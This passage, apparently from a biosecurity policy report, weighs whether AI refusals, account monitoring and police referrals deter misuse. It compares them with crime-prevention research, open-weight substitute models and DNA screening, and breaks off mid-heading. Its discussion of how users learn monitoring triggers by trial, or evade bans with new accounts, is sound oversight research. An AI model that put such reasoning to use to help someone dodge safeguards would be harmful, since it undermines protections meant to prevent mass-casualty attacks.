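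The term comes from Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), which describes two mechanisms. Deterrence occurs when offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches, and therefore how likely they are to be arrested. Discouragement occurs when they decide that a kind of crime is no longer worth the effort, even where it is as easy as before.

The clearest case of deterrence involved a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in northern England. Only two had working cameras and three had dummies, but vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. It became widely known that the cameras had helped catch some young vandals, and one of the camera buses had toured local schools. Children knew that some buses had cameras but didn't know which ones.

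Burglars on a British housing estate often broke into homes for the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project replaced the meters only in homes that burglars had already robbed, yet the risk of burglary fell throughout the estate. Discouragement probably explains the drop, because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of coins.

Diffusion can also make a successful measure look useless. Thefts and vandalism in the University of Surrey's car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after a camera was installed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that incidents fell just as much in the one car park the camera did not cover. A researcher who used that car park as the comparison would have concluded that the camera did nothing. Something else may have reduced crime across the whole university, but Clarke and Weisburd favour diffusion as the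 explanation, partly because guards using the system soon made several arrests.

As of 1994, researchers had come across diffusion only by accident, so their accounts of what offenders believed are mostly explanations after the fact.

### Benefits that begin early

If a measure works by changing offenders' beliefs, crime may fall before the measure starts. In the English town of Burnley, recorded crime began to fall a month before the first street camera went up. *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention* (Smith, Clarke and Pease, 2002) found 52 prevention projects with data detailed enough to reveal an early fall, and 22 of them showed one.

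That proportion probably overstates the effect. Authorities tend to act when crime is at its worst, so some of these falls would have happened anyway. Also, only seven of the 22 studies contained a plausible reason for an early benefit. Smith and colleagues also describe a police force that used decoy cars to catch thieves. Vehicle crime fell more once the police publicised the operation, but the researchers suspect publicity works only when enough real activity makes it believable.

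AI companies also announce safeguards before introducing them. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI described new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons, which would begin to take effect over the following weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Someone who thought the limits were already in force may have hesitated, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

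### American targets after September 2001

Terrorists may be harder to deter than vandals and burglars. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 displaced terrorism from the United States to American targets abroad. Their statistical model covered 1994 to 2013 and allowed attacks in each setting to depend on earlier attacks in both. Attacks fell significantly in both settings, whereas displacement would have increased attacks abroad.

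Hsu and colleagues explain that most foreign groups hostile to the United States were fighting local conflicts and rarely attacked in other countries. Tighter security inside the United States hardly affected their plans, so they had no lost attacks to replace elsewhere. This explains why attacks abroad did not rise, but not why they fell. The United States also expanded its military and intelligence operations overseas in those years, and those operations, rather than diffusion, may have caused part of the fall.

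Counting attacks also leaves out how deadly they are. A later study by the same researchers, *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23% to about 64%. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was 18 percentage points. With those countries included, the number of deadly attacks would have fallen only if total attacks had dropped by more than 64%. Refusals could similarly make attempts fewer but more dangerous on average if they mainly discourage people with little ability.

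Research on domestic extremism is more encouraging. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits into Evaluations of Counterterrorism* examined U.S. government actions against animal rights and environmental terrorism. It found no displacement, and several of the actions seem to have brought wider benefits.

### Hidden and visible protection

The best evidence that uncertainty helps defenders comes from car theft. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police find the car after a theft. American cars with LoJack had no outward sign of it, so thieves could not avoid them. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1997) found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack was available. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports declines of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost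 20% in Los Angeles, though other causes may have contributed.

In Mexico, by contrast, thieves could tell which cars had LoJack, because Ford installed it only in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) estimates that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, which prevented about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, offsetting almost a fifth of the gain. Whether LoJack protected other people's cars or endangered some of them therefore seems to have depended on whether thieves could tell which cars had it.

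A refusal resembles the Mexican programme, because the user learns immediately that this model will not help and can try another. Monitoring is more like a hidden transmitter, because users cannot tell whether a company has flagged their account or contacted the police. Someone who suspects that any AI company might do so has a reason to avoid them all, including those that do not monitor their users.

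### Fear of a report to the police

Monitoring deters people in this way only if they believe that companies act on what they find. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for judging that figure. It also gave no breakdown, so outsiders do not know whether any of the referrals concerned biological or chemical weapons. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. Anthropic reported two users to the police within six weeks but has published no threshold for doing so, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026).

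Nobody has measured whether such reports deter anyone, so this mechanism is only plausible for AI. The possibility of a report did not deter at least one man, who began telling ChatGPT in March 2026 about plans to kill a former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, police in Florida arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking (IT之家, *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了*, 2026). OpenAI states on its website that it may report imminent threats (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026), but few users are likely to read such policies.

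News coverage of these cases could make the threat more credible. It could also teach careful people to say less, so that monitoring mostly finds careless ones. A company that advertises its monitoring as a deterrent therefore loses some of its ability to detect plans. For a catastrophic attack, that may be worthwhile if the people who stay away from AI also lose its help.

### Half-formed plans

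A refusal might also discourage someone whose plan is still vague. A person who asks a dangerous question out of anger or curiosity may conclude from a refusal that the project will be difficult, and drop it. OpenAI seems to hope for a similar effect. It is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on ways to intervene earlier when a user appears fixated on hurting people, and it plans to let ChatGPT end such conversations.

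Discouragement could also spread from one person to others. Clarke and Weisburd cite a study of robberies on New York buses and subways. The robberies rose quickly after a few offenders showed that the crime was safe and profitable. Preventive measures then seemed to reverse this process, with discouragement spreading among offenders. If refusals prevented the first successful attack with AI help, they might also prevent imitations of it. This is speculative, since mass-casualty attacks are too rare to observe such a pattern.

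The developers' reports on misuse contain no clear example of a refusal that ended a plan. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and its own locally run AI models, so a refusal was unlikely to discourage it.

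However, such reports would miss most cases where discouragement worked. Investigators can find traces of an organisation that carries on, but they are unlikely to notice a person who loses interest and stops asking. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence that discouragement doesn't work.

### Leads for investigators

The evidence is better for detection. The user whose request ChatGPT refused also asked it to edit status reports on the broader programme. OpenAI learned from them about thousands of fake accounts and attempts to intimidate critics at home and abroad, and could then look for matching activity online. If OpenAI had banned the account at the first refused request, it might have missed some of this, so cutting a user off quickly can conflict with learning what else the user is doing.

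Flagging an account helps only if someone recognises the danger and acts on it. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a user in Canada, and the company banned the account after human review. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI said it had not told the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had named the attacker. OpenAI says that under its revised rules it would have referred the case to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026).

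A test of imminence is especially unsuitable for biological weapons, because a project that takes many months may not look imminent until it is almost complete. Early signs are also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" where the same request could be innocent or abusive, and many biology questions fall into this zone. A lower threshold would catch more plots but also send more innocent scientists' conversations to the police.

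Flagging more messages requires more reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Monrad and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want better ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement and call this an increasingly crucial complement to refusals and access controls. Such a system could connect an ambiguous conversation with an ambiguous purchase, though no public case shows that this has stopped a biological attack.

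### Uncertainty about DNA suppliers

Sentinel Bio has made uncertainty an explicit aim of DNA security. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an IFP essay by Sentinel Bio staff, calls this aim strategic ambiguity and says that policies and disclosures should not let a malicious buyer easily identify which suppliers might let an order through. The essay cites LoJack as a precedent because car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had the device.

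The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because car thieves steal repeatedly. The table shows the chance that someone who picks targets at random will pick at least one that is protected.

| Share protected | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A professional thief may therefore fear a device that hardly any cars have, while someone who needs only one DNA order has much less to fear from equally rare checks. Sentinel Bio's own model of DNA screening is consistent with this. In the model, a buyer may give up beforehand, find a supplier that does not screen, get past a weak check, or be reported, and a buyer who fails may try again. Screening by a small minority of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but the benefit rises quickly once more than 50% to 60% do it. The target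 is more than 80%.

The table also assumes that every attempt carries a new risk, as it does when a thief chooses another car. But a customer whose first order goes through has learned something about that supplier, as has a user whose first question gets an answer about that model. People who can test boundaries by trial soon learn where they are. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who had studied how Facebook enforces its rules and created backup accounts in case Facebook removed some. Clarke and Weisburd discuss a proposal that police rotate short crackdowns unpredictably between places, so that offenders' knowledge keeps going out of date. AI companies could similarly vary what triggers a human review.

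People learn by trial most easily when failure has no consequences. A user who receives many refusals without any follow-up may reasonably conclude that asking is safe, and refusals will then deter very little. The bus cameras would probably have lost their effect too if nobody had caught any vandals. Clarke and Weisburd accept that offenders may eventually discover that a threat is empty, but argue that the benefits up to that point may have been worthwhile.

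### What the public needs to know

Uncertainty about which suppliers screen has a drawback, because information that helps an attacker choose a supplier also helps the public judge whether suppliers are doing their job. IFP's essay warns against public lists of companies that screen, since they would show attackers which ones to avoid. The new American policy on synthetic DNA nevertheless includes a public list of approved suppliers, because buyers with federal funding need to know where they may buy. The list leaves some uncertainty, since a company not on it may screen anyway. IFP's essay favors nationwide laws, which would give buyers reason to expect checks from every supplier in the country.

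Secrecy can also protect companies from criticism. Some DNA suppliers that claimed to screen did so poorly, and outsiders discovered this only by testing them. Sentinel Bio's staff have seen three such studies that remain unpublished, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses. The staff also want independent auditors to hold the industry to account. Auditors could do both by giving named results to the company and its regulator and publishing only industry-wide results, but everyone else would then have to trust the regulator to act.

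Public rankings of AI models by how readily they answer dangerous questions pose the same problem. They put pressure on careless developers and inform legislators, but they also help malicious users find the most permissive models. Secrecy would protect less here than it does for DNA suppliers, however, because anyone can test a model's refusals in minutes. Evaluators could reasonably publish overall refusal rates and withhold details of particular failures until the developer has fixed them.

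The case for secrecy is stronger for the exact triggers for monitoring, since users cannot easily discover them. But innocent users also need protection from mistaken reports. Companies could meet much of that need by publishing how many people they report, for what broad kinds of threat, and how often the police find a real danger. These figures would also make the threat of being reported more believable, which a secret programme cannot do.

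## Substitute routes: are refusals pointless if an unguarded model exists?

The simplest objection to AI refusals is that someone whom one model refuses can ask another. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A comparable model without effective safeguards is available.
2. People whom the guarded models refuse will find it and use it.
3. It will give them the same help.

Refusals prevent nothing if all three are entirely true, but they keep some of their value if the three are only partly true. The usual candidate for the unguarded model is an open-weight one, because its developer cannot monitor it or take it back after people download it.

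### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones in general ability by several months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, put the lag at about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in April. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months.

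Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included some private tests, which are harder for a developer to prepare a model for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. A real laboratory problem is more like an unseen test than a published one, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to how much help an open-weight model would give.

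The gap looks smaller for biological knowledge. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model on practical troubleshooting in biology and found it only 1.2 percentage points behind its best hosted model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on a test of expert scientific reasoning, compared with 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 72% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 open-weight models on a molecular biology test written by specialists. The models scored between 43% and 59%, while the median expert scores below 33%. An open-weight model comparable to hosted ones is therefore available for questions that a knowledgeable colleague could answer.

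The gap is wider on longer tasks. On CAISI's private software engineering test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Coaching someone through months of failed experiments may resemble such a task more than an exam, but there seems to be no public estimate of the lag for that kind of help. Governments have measured cybersecurity more closely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI warns against applying its figure to other abilities.

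The value of a substitute also depends on how useful hosted models were at the same level of ability. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In the Active Site trial, hosted models from that summer gave novices no detectable help in completing the core workflow. So the substitute available in spring 2026 may have been nearly as good as a model that was of little practical use to beginners.

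That is less reassuring by the end of the year. If the lag is eight months, the best open-weight models of December 2026 would match the hosted models of April. One of those was Claude Mythos Preview, and biologists using it scored far higher on a planning exercise than with the internet alone. But AISI cautions that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump in cyber ability, and the same doubt applies to biology.

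### Safeguards on open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the refusal layer. AISI says that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse, and most people who download it will probably leave that training in place, but users can alter their own copies. Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals are not a durable safeguard for them.

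Removing hazardous material from the training data is more promising, because its effects stay with the weights. Thinking Machines suggests that much biological knowledge rests on specific experimental findings, which a model learns from specific documents and cannot easily deduce. Early research found that filtering out such documents lowered scores on tests of hazardous knowledge and left unrelated abilities intact. But Thinking Machines calls the approach an open question, since a model that reasons well enough might work out what its developer removed. The practice is also not routine. The filters Reflection describes for Beam targeted duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and the company leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

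When a model lacks durable safeguards, developers justify releasing it mainly by comparing it with models that people can already download. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that releasing a coding model openly was unlikely to add catastrophic biological or chemical risk, because the model performed no better than similar open models. Thinking Machines reached the same conclusion about its Inkling models after testing versions that did not refuse. Reflection rates Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning Beam does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

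This reasoning is sound for a model in the middle of the field. Beam came eighth of the 13 on the molecular biology test, so its release did not raise the best score among models that anyone could download. A less capable model can still add risk if it is cheaper or easier to use, which Thinking Machines says it considered. However, the company that releases the most capable model cannot use this argument, and small increases can add up. If each of ten new models scores two points above the previous best, the best available score rises by 20 points, even though each developer may consider its own two-point increase immaterial.

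### Who would switch

Open-weight models are widely used. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), as quoted by longform.social, counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In late 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models there came from Chinese laboratories.

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees began investigating this practice with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). The inquiry covers the implications for national security, cybersecurity and the economy of building these models into consumer platforms, business software and systems with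 access to sensitive information. Even if those companies switched to American open-weight models, the substitute route would remain, since anyone could download those too.

The commercial popularity of these models is good evidence that they are easy to find and useful for real work, but much weaker evidence that someone refused by a hosted model would switch to one. A company has engineers to choose a model, run it and check its output. So does a state or an organised group, and the covert Chinese campaign that continued after ChatGPT refused to help was already running its own models. A lone novice may not know which model is good enough, or may take the refusal as a sign that the project is hopeless. Research on displacement suggests that some blocked offenders do give up, but it cannot be used to estimate how many would do so with AI, where switching takes so little effort.

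Hardware limits somewhat delay individuals' access to frontier-level capabilities, but don't prevent it. The strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier. An organisation with its own servers would face a shorter lag.

Switching also makes misuse harder to detect, because a hosted model's developer may notice a worrying pattern in an account but cannot see what someone does with a downloaded copy. If refusals send a determined person to an unmonitored model, investigators lose a possible lead. Developers therefore have a reason to promptly review accounts whose requests are refused, since the refused request may be the last one they see.

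### The share of people with a substitute

In the product model, refusals prevent *A* × *B* × (*q* − *q*′) successes: the number of attempts, times the chance of passing the other barriers, times the drop that refusals cause at their own step. Suppose that a share *s* of the people making attempts can get exactly the same help elsewhere. Refusals make no difference to them, so the number of successes prevented becomes

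*A* × *B* × (*q* − *q*′) × (1 − *s*)

In the report's first example, which uses invented numbers, refusals prevent 28.8 successes after the other barriers have eroded. If 70% of people have a substitute, refusals prevent 8.6.

| Share with a substitute | Successes prevented, other barriers strong | Successes prevented, other barriers eroded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 28.8 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.9 |
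| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

Refusals therefore prevent more successes when another barrier weakens, because more people can complete the rest of the project, but fewer when people have a substitute, because it gives them another way past the step that refusals protect. If 70% of people have a substitute, the average chance of passing that step despite refusals rises from 0.1 to 0.31. The chance without refusals is still 0.4, so refusals now reduce it by only 0.09, down from 0.3.

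Both kinds of erosion can happen at once, for example if automated laboratories spread while open-weight models improve. In the example, refusals prevented three successes when the other barriers were strong and nobody had a substitute. After the other barriers erode, refusals prevent more than three unless about 90% of people have a substitute. Someone who argues that refusals are losing their value because open-weight models are catching up must therefore show that substitutes are spreading faster than the other barriers are weakening.

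The factor 1 − *s* applies only if the substitute restores all the help that refusals withhold. If it restores only a fraction *e* of that help, the factor becomes 1 − *s* × *e*. If 70% of people used a substitute that restored half of the lost help, refusals would still prevent 18.7 of the 28.8 successes they prevent when there is no substitute. The lag matters because it keeps *e* below one for tasks that the newest models can do and older ones cannot.

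A different assumption overstates the benefit of refusals. The formula treats people with and without a substitute as equally able to pass the other barriers, but those who can run an unguarded model are probably more capable. Suppose they account for 70% of attempts and are three times as likely as the rest to pass the other barriers. If the average chance of passing those barriers stays the same, refusals would prevent only 3.6 successes instead of 8.6, because they would mainly affect the people least likely to succeed. An estimate of *s* should therefore weight people by their chance of success instead of counting them equally.

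No one has measured *s*, and a single value would be misleading because *s* depends on the kind of help requested. For general biological knowledge, it may be close to one among people who look for a substitute. For help that only the newest models can give, it should be close to zero until an open-weight model catches up. The objection that refusals are pointless is therefore strong when a model refuses to explain what any good open-weight model explains, but weak when it refuses to give the most advanced help.

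### Buying time

If open-weight models match each new ability within a year, refusals can withhold it for a year at most. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this delay is still valuable. She calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

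Toner argues that although the best model keeps getting more expensive to train, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Being able to help a novice make a biological weapon is one such level. Restricting it permanently would mean controlling ever cheaper and more common computers, which Toner expects would be intrusive and ineffective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that keeping AI out of the wrong hands is a brittle policy because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to such adaptation as a complement to restricting what AI can do.

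Open-weight models' lag behind hosted models protects people only while the hosted models refuse to help with misuse. If a company sold unrestricted access to its newest model, attackers could use the model's new abilities on the day of release, however far behind the open-weight models were.

The value of the time depends on how people use it. Suppose that the 1,000 attempts in the example are a year's worth and that refusals hold for six months before everyone has a substitute. Refusals prevent 14.4 successes in that time, and then the rate returns to 38.4 a year. If governments add a check during those six months that halves everyone's chance of success, the rate rises only to 19.2 a year, and the gain continues after refusals stop working.

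For biology, Toner suggests closer screening of purchases of key materials and services, vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She describes these as a sketch, not as expert recommendations. All of them work no matter which AI model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

Most of them also take longer than the buffer seems to last. If a dangerous new ability appeared in a guarded model in December 2026 and open-weight models lagged by four to eight months, they would have it between April and August 2027. The new American rules on DNA orders do not take full effect until October 2027. Vaccine research usually takes much longer.

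The record so far is poor. Toner thought the buffer for one important ability, helping novices create known pathogens, had already begun, and cited OpenAI's early 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of it. Open-weight models reached roughly the level of GPT-5 by April 2026, and for most of the time in between, the United States had no settled policy on DNA screening. The Active Site trial suggests that the ability arrived later than OpenAI feared, at least for laboratory work, so some of the buffer may remain, though through luck rather than preparation.

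Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous ability, and better forecasting can let preparation begin sooner. Thinking Machines proposes delaying release in stages. A developer would first give a limited group monitored access, then widen access as evidence accumulates, and publish the weights only if society's defences are ready. The company has not yet said how it would measure readiness, and a competitor can still undo the benefit by publishing an equally capable model first.

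Toner also admits that the strategy could fail. Progress might be so fast that several threats arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much more capable. In the second case there would be no buffer, because no refusal can affect a model already on someone's computer.

### Clauses about other developers' models

Developers have begun to account for substitute models in their safety policies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI might lower its requirements in a capability area if it rigorously confirms that another company has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the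 other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on its legal obligations, confirms that the *Preparedness Framework* remains in use.

Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. Its original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which hold whatever its competitors do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plans include maintaining or improving protections against its models helping with known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's plan to keep these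 safeguards therefore does not depend on whether a competitor releases an unguarded model, but the policy is voluntary and the July version was the fifth of the year.

There is a reasonable case for such provisions. Refusals hinder biologists and other legitimate users just as much after a substitute appears, but their benefit is multiplied by 1 − *s*, so at some point a refusal burdens researchers and protects almost nobody. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. A published rule with conditions is also better than relaxing safeguards without telling anyone, which a company under commercial pressure might otherwise do.

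Each developer may cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the competitor sets a minimum for its safeguards, but the least careful company with a comparable model determines that minimum. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to one company's decision at a time.

In the running example, 70% of people have a substitute and refusals prevent 8.6 expected successes. Suppose three guarded companies relax their safeguards one after another, each giving another 10% of people a substitute. Each change adds about 2.9 expected successes, which is a tenth of what refusals would prevent if nobody had a substitute. Each company could argue that its increase is not meaningful, but after the third change everyone has a substitute and refusals prevent no successes.

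A company that relied on public benchmarks could conclude too early that a competitor's open-weight model was an equal substitute, because those benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than other measures do. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation but does not define it, and its own leadership makes the final decision.

Measuring a model against a fixed baseline avoids part of the problem. OpenAI's governance framework defines meaningful help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is set relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under these definitions, a model does not count as less dangerous just because its competitors have caught up. But the definitions do not determine whether a company may relax its safeguards. That would require someone to judge the companies' decisions together, and Anthropic's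 policy recommends that third parties, not the developers, decide whether each company's case for safety is adequate.

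## Comparing refusals with other barriers: joint effect and cost

AI refusals, DNA screening and oversight of laboratories compete for money, expert staff and political attention. Strengthening refusals makes sense if the extra effort would prevent more harm there than elsewhere, with drawbacks that society can accept. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The available evidence consists of expert forecasts, arguments about which controls governments can enforce, and recent tests of how often AI models refuse legitimate biology.

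### What experts expected from two barriers together

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities or if companies and governments took certain precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which conducted the study, reports these medians for the experts:

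| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers about the effect of AI's abilities. Both groups thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. Based on the experts' median answers, the two precautions together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90%.

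The 0.4% figure applies to a world with much stronger controls than the present one, so it is not an estimate of what refusals achieve. The scenario's AI safeguards included protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and a requirement that the most advanced models stay closed, which would largely remove the open-weight substitute. For screening, the scenario assumed that major economies would make all suppliers of synthetic DNA check customers and orders. Neither condition holds at the end of 2026.

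The combined figure also does not show how much each precaution contributes, which an assessor with a limited budget would want to know. If the precautions' effects multiply, each could remove about 68% of the added risk on its own, or one could remove 85% and the other 30%.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. Within months, the researchers and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has likely also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk. No public trial has shown AI enabling half of non-experts to synthesise a virus, and in the Active Site trial, about 5% of novices with AI finished the core laboratory workflow.

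Taken literally, the survey results imply that the annual risk had already reached 1.5% by the spring of 2025. But when the institute surveyed a different group later that year, as Parry and colleagues describe, the median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have held different views, or a high test score may have seemed more alarming as a hypothetical than it did once a model had achieved it.

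The medians are also hard to reconcile. The experts' median risk was 1.25% if a model helped half of all non-experts to make a virus and 1.5% if it scored highly on a written test, although the first would be a far greater practical change. The figures could still be consistent if a model that passed the test would greatly help trained people too. More probably, they are rough guesses, and the difference between them means little.

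### Why such forecasts are weak evidence

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%. The 15 people who best predicted the Active Site results gave a median of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. Ten of them were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. In an earlier tournament, according to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters also generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than experts did. Someone who trusted forecasting skill over subject knowledge would therefore choose a lower baseline, though skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

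Such epidemics are too rare for events to settle the disagreement soon. The chance of a decade without one is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Forecasts about precautions are even harder to check, because nobody can score them unless governments and companies adopt those precautions.

Conditional forecasts also mix cause with association. Someone told to assume that AI passes a difficult test by 2026 may infer that AI is progressing faster in general, and raise their risk estimate for that reason too. The increase therefore overstates the effect of the tested ability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. Workshop participants considered using language models to simulate experts, but human expert groups disagree so much that even the baseline for judging the simulations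 is uncertain.

The forecasts are reasonable evidence that informed people expect AI safeguards and DNA screening to work well together, but they are far too imprecise to guide how to divide a budget between the two.

### The case for controlling supplies

In *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the technology policy writer Dean Ball argues that AI is the wrong place to intervene, mainly because controls on it would be hard to enforce. Software is a form of knowledge that spreads easily, and a person planning an attack will ignore rules that honest companies obey. To keep capable models from everyone with bad intentions, a government would have to remove open models, scientific datasets and common programming tools from the internet, which Ball thinks would take something like China's national firewall. Laboratory equipment, by contrast, is physical and specialised, so a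 government can regulate it strictly without much damage to free speech or research. Ball's proposals include export controls on synthesis equipment, mandatory DNA screening, identity checks for customers of automated laboratories, and diplomacy to persuade other countries to adopt these measures.

This is a strong argument against trying to ban unsafe models everywhere, but a much weaker one against refusals, because a company can make its own model refuse without policing the internet. Ball also doubted that a model trained on the internet could add much to what is already there, and cited a RAND exercise in which language models made no significant difference to attack plans. Models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic judges that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else, though no laboratory trial has yet confirmed this.

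AI is also making physical controls harder to run. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, describes how researchers led by Microsoft used AI protein-design tools to expose a weakness in DNA screening software. After its developers improved the software, it missed only about 3% of problematic sequences in further tests. Automated laboratories have fewer people present to notice something wrong, and NTI's *Risky Business* concludes that designers will need to build safeguards into them deliberately.

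Screening also examines orders better than it examines the people placing them. Edward You represented the FBI in work on the 2010 guidance for DNA suppliers. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the group had to ask what customers were ordering and with what intent. It developed lists of worrying sequences but did much less about intent. A long conversation with an AI model may contain evidence of intent that a purchase order lacks, although careful people will hide it there too.

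### The case for safeguards at the model

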